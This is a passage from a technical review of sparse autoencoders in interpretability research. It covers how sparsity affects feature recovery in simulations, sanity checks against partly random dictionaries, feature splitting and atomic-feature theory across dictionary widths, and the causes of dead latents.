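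A rough calculation suggests that the encoder is why the SAE doesn't learn the true features. When half the pairs are nested, the strengths of the true features on an input add up to about 9, while the activations in the arbitrary 128-latent dictionary add up to about 23, so with exact activations the true features would have the lower penalty. But an encoder that measures each feature along its own direction also picks up interference from the others, typically about 0.5, which is large compared with strengths of 1 to 2. At λ = 0.001, the lower penalty reduces the loss by only 0.014, and a reconstruction error of length 0.17 would cancel that. A trained encoder can do better than this simple one, but it would have to do much better for the true features to give the lower loss. The diffuse solution may be the best that this kind of SAE can do at these penalties.

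The theories of absorption discussed earlier do not cover this case either. Zhang and colleagues' threshold in *HiPACE* also compares dictionaries with ideal activations. Tang and colleagues study where training can stall, but the stalled solutions they describe have a reconstruction error above zero, while the error here is almost zero.

### A small simulation where more sparsity helps

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a small network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and keeps 22 of them. It reports how many of those 22 were recovered by SAEs with 128 latents, counting a feature as recovered if some latent had a similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. With an L1 penalty, raising λ from 0.003 to 0.1 increased the share recovered from 15% to 77%. With TopK, lowering k from 13 to 4 increased it from 11% to 100%. Reconstruction got worse in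 both cases, and with TopK the error rose more than thirtyfold.

An average input contains only about 1.6 of the 32 features, so even four active latents are more than enough. Every setting tested was too dense, and greater sparsity brought the number of active latents closer to the number of features present. At the densest settings, the SAEs found almost nothing beyond chance, since 128 random directions in eight dimensions would pass the same test for about 11% of features.

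A latent can match a feature's direction without detecting the feature. Even in a well-trained SAE, the matched latents for 2 of the 22 features never fired when their feature was present. The network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. If the matching ignores sign, one latent matches both features in a pair perfectly, but it fires for only one of them, so an auditor relying on it would miss the other.

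### Precision and recall with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* is a much larger simulation, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 present on each input. Some features are hundreds of times more common than others. About two-thirds belong to trees in which a child appears only with its parent and never with its siblings. The features also have random correlations. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, which is meant to match the situation in language models.

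The researchers judged each latent by how well it detected the true feature that it matched best. As L0 increased from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell, as in the first-letter experiments on Gemma 2 2B. A weak signal may come from a feature that is faintly present or from interference by other features, so letting more latents fire catches more faint features but also more interference. When the researchers made each feature's strength vary more, in every design the latents' directions improved but their F1 scores fell.

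No L0 gave both high precision and high recall. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1, about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contain information that the SAEs fail to extract. The 0.88 is also a poor measure of how many of the features the SAEs learned, because it is an average over latents. At least three-quarters of the features have no latent of their own, and their absence doesn't lower the average.

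The researchers conclude that current SAEs are the problem, because the simulated data satisfies the linear representation hypothesis by construction. This is reasonable but incomplete, because some of the shortfall must come from feature hedging in such a narrow dictionary.

In the simulation, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five designs tested but recovered the true features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. With fewer dimensions, feature directions overlapped more, and the other four designs reconstructed the data less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed it better, even as its match to the true features got worse, because it used accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error.

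### Three features out of 3,200

The simulation in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is simpler but more crowded, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features are independent, and each input contains 20 of them on average. The researchers gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. A feature counted as recovered if its similarity to at least one latent was above 0.8. By that measure, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%.

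The researchers suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. If so, the limit helps even though the number of features per input varies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK can adjust to this variation but still did far worse.

The 7–9% recovery rates mentioned earlier come from a second version, in which some features were much more common than others. The same three designs found almost only the most common features, and TopK's recovery fell to 43%. An auditor looking for a rare feature would have done badly with any of the four designs.

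### Partly random dictionaries on real activations

The same researchers then tested whether the usual scores could distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one on a language model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder columns stayed at their random starting values. In the second, each decoder column could change only while its similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. In the third, the encoder rows stayed random.

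These are the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy with one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test swaps latent activations between inputs to change one fact, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts unchanged. The researchers also had a language model describe 200 latents from each SAE and then predict from the descriptions when the latents would fire. The model's accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random initialization.

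The scores are close, but the restricted SAEs could learn more than "random" suggests. A decoder column with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. Both versions with a restricted decoder also had a fully trained encoder, which determines when latents fire, and the description and probing scores depend on when they fire. The random encoder is a fairer test of those two scores. With it, only about 30% of latents had a description accuracy above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

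The full results also show a larger advantage for training than the headline comparison does. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds each. They explained more variance in all 30.

The experiment still shows that a good score is weak evidence for any particular latent. With tens of thousands of latents, some will track a given concept by chance, and the probing test picks the best one. The researchers also found that reconstruction improves early, while most decoder columns are still near their random starting directions. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly reports that when training is short, reconstruction can seem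 to have converged while the decoder columns from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

### Why the recovery rates are not comparable

The simulations differ in almost everything that affects how many features an SAE finds, including what counts as finding one.

| Simulation | Features and dimensions | Latents | Average features present | Test for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
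| Plascencia | 256 in 64 | 256 or 512 | 4 to 8 | Own latent, similarity of at least 0.95 | 0–3.6% |
| *Sanity Checks*, equal frequencies | 3,200 in 100 | 3,200 | 20 | Any latent, similarity above 0.8 | 0.1% for BatchTopK, 99.9% for TopK |
| *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* | 22 of 32 kept, in 8 | 128 | 1.6 of all 32 | Any latent, similarity of at least 0.90, sign ignored | 11–100% |
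| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 in 768 | 4,096 | 34 | No cut-off, F1 averaged over latents | Up to 0.88 |

The cut-offs are not directly comparable between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. A similarity of 0.90 is fairly easy to reach by chance in eight dimensions, whereas even 0.8 is practically impossible in 100. Plascencia's stricter test also makes that SAE look worse. At the best penalty, about 23 of the 256 features had a latent with a similarity of at least 0.90, but only about one passed at 0.95.

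Results can differ even on the same simulated data. *Sanity Checks* trained its four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data and measured the average similarity between true features and their closest latents. TopK scored highest and Matryoshka lowest, although Matryoshka had the best latents in the original study. Every design also scored higher with a k of 100 than with a k of 20, which is surprising because the true L0 is 34. The two studies used different training settings and different measures of recovery. The original study had also modified Matryoshka training to reduce dead latents, which had been lowering its scores. A ranking of SAE designs may therefore depend as much on the details of training and measurement as on the designs.

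## The same activations described with hundreds or many thousands of latents

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers train SAEs of several widths on the same activations and compare the results. Compared with a smaller SAE, a wider one usually keeps some latents, replaces others with more specific ones, and adds some that had no counterpart. Researchers disagree about which of these changes bring the latents closer to the model's own features.

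### From one base64 latent to 34 million latents

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found an SAE latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Leask and colleagues recount that a larger SAE had three latents in its place. One fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. This became the standard example of feature splitting.

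A year later, Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* calculates that these would have 83, 333 and 2,833 latents per dimension if the model had the same shape as GPT-3, compared with the eight mostly used in Anthropic's earlier work. The largest dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked, which looks more like finding new features than splitting existing ones.

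The same post pairs safety-relevant latents from the smallest dictionary with counterparts in the largest. A latent for making weapons or drugs corresponds to a narrower one for making drugs. A latent for villainous plots to take over the world corresponds to an arguably broader one for expressions of a desire to seize power. An auditor who moved from one dictionary to the other would have to interpret the latents again.

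When a broad latent in a small SAE splits into several narrow ones in a larger SAE, the narrow latents may be the model's real features, which the small SAE combines because it has too few latents to represent them separately. Alternatively, the broad latent may be the real feature, and the split may be a by-product of how SAEs are trained.

### Two clusters and a thousand latents

The second reading is at least possible. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses data in which every point comes from one of two round Gaussian clusters. Two latents are enough to identify a point's cluster, but a randomly constructed SAE with many latents can have a lower total loss than the ideal SAE with two. Shi and colleagues report that in 100 dimensions, 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best pair at every penalty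 weight tested up to about 7. The result holds even with infinitely many data points.

The earlier formula for a single latent shows why extra latents lower the loss. If the points scatter with a standard deviation of 1 along a direction perpendicular to both cluster centres, we can add a latent that fires only when a point's position a along that direction is above λ/2. It lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² on those inputs and doesn't change it on the others. At λ = 6 the latent fires on only about one input in 740, but the loss still falls. A Gaussian has no upper limit, so some inputs are above the threshold however large λ is. The extra latents describe real variation in the data, but only the scatter around the two centres.

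Wide SAEs reconstruct a language model's activations better mostly because those activations have structure. In curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to reconstruction error at different widths (cited by Shi and colleagues), doubling the width removes about 16% of the reducible error on GPT-2 small's activations, but under 3% on Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. However, that structure may include features that each occupy several dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models this case, in which an SAE can use its extra latents to cover one such feature more finely instead of learning new ones.

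Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. One yes-or-no attribute the model uses is whether that name comes first or second. SAEs trained on this task split the attribute into ten or more latents. Each fired on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common, and the groups hardly overlapped. Similar latents appeared with other random seeds and other training data more often than chance would predict, so the split was not just overfitting. The researchers do not call it a failure, since a yes-or-no attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of these activations.

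The same SAEs also largely missed the repeated name, which is a more serious flaw than the split. At the attention head where the researchers saw the split, the model represents both the unrepeated name and the repeated one, and removing either representation affected the output about equally. But across a wide range of widths and penalties, the SAEs found latents for many of the unrepeated names and few for the repeated ones. The unrepeated names had slightly longer directions, and when the researchers shortened these, more latents for repeated names appeared. A dictionary can therefore have many latents for one attribute and almost none for another that matters just as much, and widening it may not correct this.

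### Why a parent and its child cannot both stay

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks which sets of latents can be optimal, regardless of what produced the data. Dorrell uses the L1 penalty and assumes that each input gets the best possible activations for the dictionary, rather than activations computed by an encoder.

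For two latents, the condition takes a simple form. Let c be the cosine similarity of their decoder columns and m the second latent's average activation. Now look only at inputs where the first latent is silent, and call the second latent's smallest and largest activations on them "low" and "high". The dictionary can be optimal only if

low ≤ m(1 − c) ≤ high

and the same must be true with the two latents exchanged. Two independent latents pass easily, because each is sometimes off and sometimes well above its average while the other is silent.

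A hierarchy of latents does not meet the condition. Suppose one latent is for dogs and another for labradors. The labrador latent is inactive whenever the dog latent is inactive, so "high" is zero. The condition then requires c = 1, which means that both latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore has no latent that fires only while another latent with a different direction is active.

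Feature splitting avoids this by giving each breed its own latent, since the labrador and poodle latents never need to fire together. Absorption also avoids it, by having the dog latent cover only breeds without their own latent. Dorrell shows that if labradors have no latent, an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. This is the hedging described earlier, derived from the same kind of condition.

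In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, about 14 million pairs of latents all satisfied the condition. Some pairs violated it when Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

The clean result on familiar text is weaker evidence than it seems, because the condition depends on the range of a latent's activations and not on how often they occur. If two columns are perpendicular, a single input on which the labrador latent reaches its average activation without the dog latent firing is enough to satisfy the condition for that pair. An SAE could therefore meet the condition even if it contained many near-perfect hierarchies.

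### One latent for every ray of data

If the dictionary could grow without limit, splitting would keep lowering the loss until no input activated more than one latent. The "blue square" latent lowered the penalty by replacing two active latents with one. A new latent can do the same for any two latents that fire together, unless their columns point the same way.

Inputs can still share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a line running outwards from the constant vector b. Inputs within λ/2 of b need no latent. Dorrell shows that the process ends when no input has a reconstruction error longer than λ/2, because another latent could not lower the loss. In a test on cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Data that vary along a single line need at most two latents, one for each direction. This fits the pairs of opposite, frequently active latents that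 other researchers have found in SAEs for Gemma 2.

Language-model activations lie on far more rays than any SAE has latents, so no real dictionary is near this limit, but the L1 penalty pushes dictionaries toward it. TopK pushes less directly, because a combined latent helps only by freeing one of the k active slots, which matters less when k is large.

### Moving latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one

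Leask and colleagues measured what the extra latents add in trained SAEs, using eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They inserted latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one, a method called stitching, and checked whether reconstruction improved. A latent that improves reconstruction carries information that the narrower SAE missed. If adding a latent makes reconstruction worse, the narrower SAE was probably representing that information already, and the stitched SAE now includes it twice.

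Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers sort latents by direction. A latent is "novel" if its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less with every column in the narrow dictionary, and a "reconstruction latent" if it is closer than that to at least one. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, the original post on the method, Bussmann and Leask report what happened when they inserted each of 1,536 latents, one at a time, into the SAE with 768:

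| Latents from the wider SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Inserting all 657 novel latents lowered the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the narrow dictionary, a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", has a similarity of only 0.35. On inputs where the "make sure" latent fires, the narrow SAE's error rises by 0.59, about twice as much as the wider SAE's. This is good evidence that the narrow dictionary lacked some features altogether.

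The 879 reconstruction latents outnumber all the latents in the narrow dictionary, so some of them must share a nearest neighbour there, as splitting would produce. For instance, the narrowest dictionary has one latent for weekdays, whose direction is close to the average of the directions for single days in the SAE with 49,152 latents. Other reconstruction latents are close to several narrow-dictionary latents, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square". To replace old latents instead of adding to them, Leask and colleagues link every pair above the threshold and exchange each linked group together. This lowers L0 on average, because the wider SAE represents the shared information with fewer active latents.

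The two groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Shi and colleagues object that it divides a continuous range of similarities. Of the 909 latents that lowered the error, 281 (nearly a third) were on the wrong side of the threshold. Some of these may only have made up for shrinkage, since a second copy of a latent can add the missing magnitude. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so the share of novel latents can't be compared between the two models.

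Inserting latents also makes more latents active on each input, which by itself tends to reduce error. Bussmann and Leask built a combined SAE of about 40,000 latents by collecting novel ones from several dictionaries and retraining the decoder. It reconstructed activations better than the original SAE with 98,304 latents, but used many more latents per input. A combined SAE with about 10,000 latents had about 110 active latents per input (its L0), compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size.

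### Latents that break down into other latents

Stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete. To test whether its latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each of the 49,152 decoder directions from about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The direction for the Android operating system combines meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and cities in California.

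To check these decompositions, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that many latents in a wide dictionary are combinations of latents from a narrow one, and that no width gives a canonical list. They recommend choosing a width to suit the task.

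The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance of the directions, though. The rest could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the latent is more than a combination. Shi and colleagues also point out that the meta-SAE works only on decoder columns, and that nobody checked the decompositions against activations or by intervening on the model. Related features may have overlapping directions in the model itself, as "December" and "Christmas" did in the small autoencoder studied by Prieto and colleagues. The Einstein direction would then decompose neatly even if the model treated Einstein as a single feature.

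### When only one dictionary fits

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the opposite view. It starts from a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a fixed set of M, each with a nonnegative coefficient. The paper calls these M features atoms.

The first theorem assumes that the directions do not overlap too much and that the data are rich enough. The first assumption requires the length of Az to be at least γ times the length of z whenever z has at most 2K nonzero entries, where A is the matrix of directions and γ is a fixed positive number. This guarantees that two different combinations of K or fewer directions never add up to the same vector. The second assumption requires that every set of K directions occurs, and that their strengths vary freely enough that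 the resulting activations do not all fit into a few lower-dimensional spaces.

Under these assumptions, any other dictionary of the same well-behaved kind that also describes every activation exactly needs at least K latents on some input. If it has fewer than M latents, it needs at least 2K of them on some input. If it has the same size and the same limit on active latents as the atomic dictionary, it is the atomic dictionary, possibly in a different order. The general versions of these theorems were proved using AI and checked in Lean, a proof checker.

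This does not rule out the "blue square" latents, which describe coloured shapes with one active latent instead of two, because the example isn't rich. No shape is red and blue at once, so some pairs of features never occur together, and the strengths of the features are fixed. If the amounts of blue and square varied separately, a single latent could not reproduce both. Whether the atomic theory applies to a language model therefore depends largely on how freely its features combine, and many features of text exclude one another.

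The theorem doesn't show that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues point out that its conclusion is so strong that it could count as evidence against the hypothesis, since SAEs of different widths learn different latents.

### Common atoms first

Their second theorem, the recovery principle, explains how those differences could arise even if the atoms are real. It says that a dictionary too small for all the atoms will still contain the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers atom i if

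pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass the test. The ones recovered at a small width should remain at every larger width.

The theorem assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every input, that the SAE has the same K, and that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. It also assumes that no atom is active every time another is, and again that the active strengths vary freely. A separate theorem covers families in which a parent atom is always active with one of two children. With enough latents, the SAE recovers which inputs activate the parent and which activate each child.

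This third result and Dorrell's appear to conflict because they come from different objectives. Dorrell's penalty rises with the sum of the activations, so silencing a parent latent lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents, and they set the limit high enough for both parent and child to be active. They also let a child be much stronger than its parent, so a child latent that always supplied a fixed share of the parent's direction would sometimes supply too much, and the parent latent cannot go below zero to correct the excess.

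The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of m, so it is a shrinking share of the dictionary. Simulations in the paper recovered many more, and the authors think a stronger theorem is possible.

### Matches from 512 to 131,072 latents

The researchers tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs of nine widths on about 90 million vectors from each model. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a partner in every larger dictionary. Partners had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and no two latents could share a partner.

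| Width | k | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 8 | 303 (59.2%) | 259 (50.6%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 5 | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,841 (69.4%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 2 | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,750 (38.9%) |

If splitting eventually replaced every broad latent, these numbers would be close to zero. Larger SAEs also kept about as many frequently active latents as smaller ones and added a long tail of rarer ones. When the researchers divided the same data into clusters instead, the clusters shrank with every increase in their number. So up to 131,072 latents, these SAEs are not simply dividing the data more finely, as they would near Dorrell's limit. The difference between SAEs and clustering comes partly from the methods themselves, because an input belongs to one cluster but activates k latents.

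The persistent latents also appeared across different sets of texts. SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on different collections shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15%, and usually about 1%, for principal components.

However, the matching rule is lenient. In the colours and shapes example, the narrow dictionary has six latents and the wide one has nine combinations. A "blue square" latent halfway between the perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions has a similarity of 0.707 with both, just enough for a match. Each of the narrow dictionary's six latents can be paired with a different combination, so all six would count as matched even though none of them exists in the wide dictionary.

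Comparing when latents fire avoids this problem. If the nine combinations are equally common, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5. Peng and colleagues repeated the test requiring a correlation of 0.7, and at a width of 4,096, 59.7% of Gemini latents and 66.4% of Nemotron latents were still persistent. Combined latents may have inflated the first Gemini figure, but they do not explain most of it.

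### Parent latents that disappear and come back

The most unusual prediction is that a parent latent lost to splitting should return when the dictionary gets large enough. The researchers looked for this in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. On average, single latents identified both broad and narrow categories best at a dictionary width of 65,536 or 131,072.

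Words beginning with "a" show the predicted dip in the Gemini SAEs. For each word opening, the table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" fires.

| Width | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" cover most of the words the broad latent misses. At 131,072 latents, the narrower latents are still present, but the broad latent fires alongside them.

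Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of latents available to a family. A parent feature, "pet", might have two children, "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best choice is a blend that fires for the whole family. With two, the best choice is one latent for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat", so no latent fires for pets in general. With three, the parent and both children can each have their own latent. Peng and colleagues call the blends "molecules".

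But k was also four times larger in the widest dictionary, and the dip disappeared when the researchers trained narrower SAEs with k = 128 as well. The return of the parent therefore can't be credited to width alone. The researchers acknowledge that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would predict. The continent results are also limited because no SAE detected continents reliably until the researchers embedded a question asking which continent the city was in, instead of the city's name.

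### Which dictionary contains the combinations?

The two accounts conflict directly over which dictionary's latents can be broken down into the other's. Leask and colleagues break latents from a wide dictionary into pieces that resemble those of a narrow one, while Peng and colleagues write the direction of a latent from a narrower dictionary as a sum of separate latents from their widest one. That latent comes from their SAE with 4,096 latents and responds to the word "transform", to the Transformers films and to electrical transformers.

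Overlapping directions can often be written in terms of one another, so neither decomposition is decisive. The amount of overlap is more informative. If the latents of a wide dictionary are combinations that share components, related latents should have similar directions. Among the Gemini latents that best matched openings such as "ab" and "ap", the median similarity fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to almost zero (0.008) at 131,072, the widest dictionary.

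Leask and colleagues may still have interpreted GPT-2 small correctly. Their SAEs grew from 768 to 98,304 latents while L0 rose only from 35 to 44. If the atomic theory is right, such dictionaries have too few active latents and should be full of combinations. Peng and colleagues think the same is true of Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, where latents for Alcatraz and other San Francisco landmarks lie close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A direct test would be to train a wide SAE with a much higher L0 on GPT-2 small, then train a meta-SAE on that SAE's directions.

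The models also differ. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas an SAE for a generative model usually describes one token at a time, including whatever the model needs to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues did not test these token-level activations, but name them as the natural next step. The evidence for a stable core so far therefore comes from a different kind of representation from the one most auditors would examine.

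### How much of a large inventory the core makes up

The figure of about 70% is for a dictionary with 4,096 latents. Those 2,974 Gemini latents have partners in the widest dictionary, where they make up only 2.3% of the 131,072 latents. Starting from the SAE with 32,768 latents gives a larger core, but it is still only 12% of the widest Gemini dictionary and 10% of the widest Nemotron one. The remaining latents may also be stable, but testing this would require even larger dictionaries.

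The share that persists also fell as dictionary size rose from 4,096 to 32,768 latents, even though the test got easier because there were only two larger dictionaries to match instead of five. Much of that loss may have little to do with dictionary size, because a second Gemini SAE with 32,768 latents and a different seed matched only 54.5% of the first one's directions.

Sparsity also changes the core. When Peng and colleagues retrained the Gemini SAE with 4,096 latents at k = 128, the persistent share fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. For Nemotron at 32,768 latents, the same change raised the share slightly, from 38.9% to 41.5%.

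Latents in the core also tend to be more common, as the recovery principle predicts. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% of the time for Gemini and 82–92% of the time for Nemotron. A latent for a rare and dangerous behaviour is therefore less likely to persist when the width changes.

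## Latents that never fire

The widths compared so far count every latent, including those that never fire, which can be the majority in the largest dictionaries. Gao and colleagues point out that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents were live in the SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. An auditor's list of live latents would have been about a third as long as a list of all of them.

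### How a latent dies

Training adjusts a weight only if a small change in it would change the loss. When a latent doesn't fire on an input, its decoder column adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its encoder row usually won't make it fire. That input therefore provides no gradient for either. If the latent doesn't fire on any input, its own weights stop changing.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two reasons a latent may never fire. The encoder gives each latent a score on each input, and if a latent's score is always negative, the ReLU always sets it to zero. In a TopK SAE, a latent with positive scores also never fires if those scores are never among the k highest.

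In both cases the latent can revive only if something else changes. A latent with negative scores can revive only if the shared vector b moves, because b shifts the scores of all latents. A latent that is repeatedly passed over because other latents have larger activations can be selected once those activations shrink.

Latents that fire at the start of training can also die during it. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Almost no latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died at the highest penalty weight, 0.1. Too high a learning rate can also kill latents, because a single oversized update can push a latent's scores below zero on every input.

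### Dead counts depend on the sample

A test can show only that a latent did not fire on the inputs tested. If a latent fires on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it stays silent on N independent inputs is about e^(−pN). A latent that fires once in a million inputs has about a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 100,000, but almost no chance in a sample of 10 million. A 95% chance of seeing a latent fire at least once requires about 3/p inputs, which is three million in this example.

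Rare latents can be among the best. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high) whose description predicted its firing with an F1 of 0.97. It fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. By the formula above, it would have a 73% chance of never firing in a test on 1,000 samples.

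Researchers use very different amounts of data to decide whether a latent is dead. Simon and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not fire on 100,000 held-out examples, while Gao and colleagues require that it not fire for 10 million tokens. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses windows of 10,000 training steps, which cover 10 to 50 million tokens, and treats counts from a single batch as noisy because rare features often look dead in one batch. In *SynthSAEBench*, the latents that the researchers counted as dead at low L0 still fired occasionally.

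*Feature Starvation* also measures a recovery rate, the share of latents dead in one window that fire in the next. This rate can mislead too, because a latent for a very rare feature may be silent in one window and fire in the next without having changed.

A latent's weights can suggest that it never fires, even before it is tested on data. Many trainers start each encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, and the two stay aligned if the latent never receives a gradient. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that in an SAE for GPT-2 small, the latents whose row and column still matched closely were almost exactly the ones with very low activity on test data. As noted earlier, a mismatch between the two can be a sign of absorption, but a near-perfect match doesn't suggest a clean latent unless the latent also fires. Comparing the weights also misses latents that learned something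 and then stopped firing.

### The same SAE on GPT-2 and AlphaFold3

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of biological molecules. The dead share also varied within ESM3, a protein model, from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, so the type of model does not fully explain the difference.

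The researchers traced this to a few dimensions of the activations that have a large, nearly constant value on every input. Suppose that one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on the large dimension adds 10 to a latent's score, so the latent fires on every input. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so the latent never fires. The other dimensions typically change the score by only about 1, so whether the latent fires depends on the sign of one random starting weight.

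To measure how severe this is, let μ be the average activation vector and σ the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. The severity ratio is

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

At the start of training b is zero, and a latent with encoder row w has the score

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and only the second part depends on what the input contains. With random encoder rows, the first part varies between latents γ times as much as the second part varies between inputs. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, the second part should reach about 4.26 standard deviations at its highest. A latent whose constant part is further below zero than that never fires. The share of such latents is

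Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In a TopK SAE, a latent has to beat roughly the k-th largest constant part instead of zero. The share that never does is about

Φ(t − 4.26/γ)

where t depends only on k/n, the fraction of latents that can be active at once. For 64 active latents out of 8,192, t is 2.42.

| γ | Score never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
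|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 50 | 47% | 99% |

The ratio is below 1 for GPT-2 and about 15 for AlphaFold3. About 98% of the latents for AlphaFold3 were dead before training, as the formula predicts.

Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial dead share was 0.89 for death by TopK and 0.82 for death by negative scores. Some layers had fewer dead latents than predicted because unusually large activations on a few inputs made latents fire that the formula counts as dead. The researchers rescale every token to the same size before computing γ, because differences in token size hide the pattern but don't affect which latents are selected. Without this step, the correlation across the layers of one vision model was −0.61.

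### Why training is slow to revive them

The ratio predicts how many latents are dead at the start, but long enough training could in principle revive them. In simulations with γ = 20, latents that were dead because others outranked them in the TopK selection revived within about 200,000 steps. Those with negative scores recovered much more slowly, and never recovered when b was frozen.

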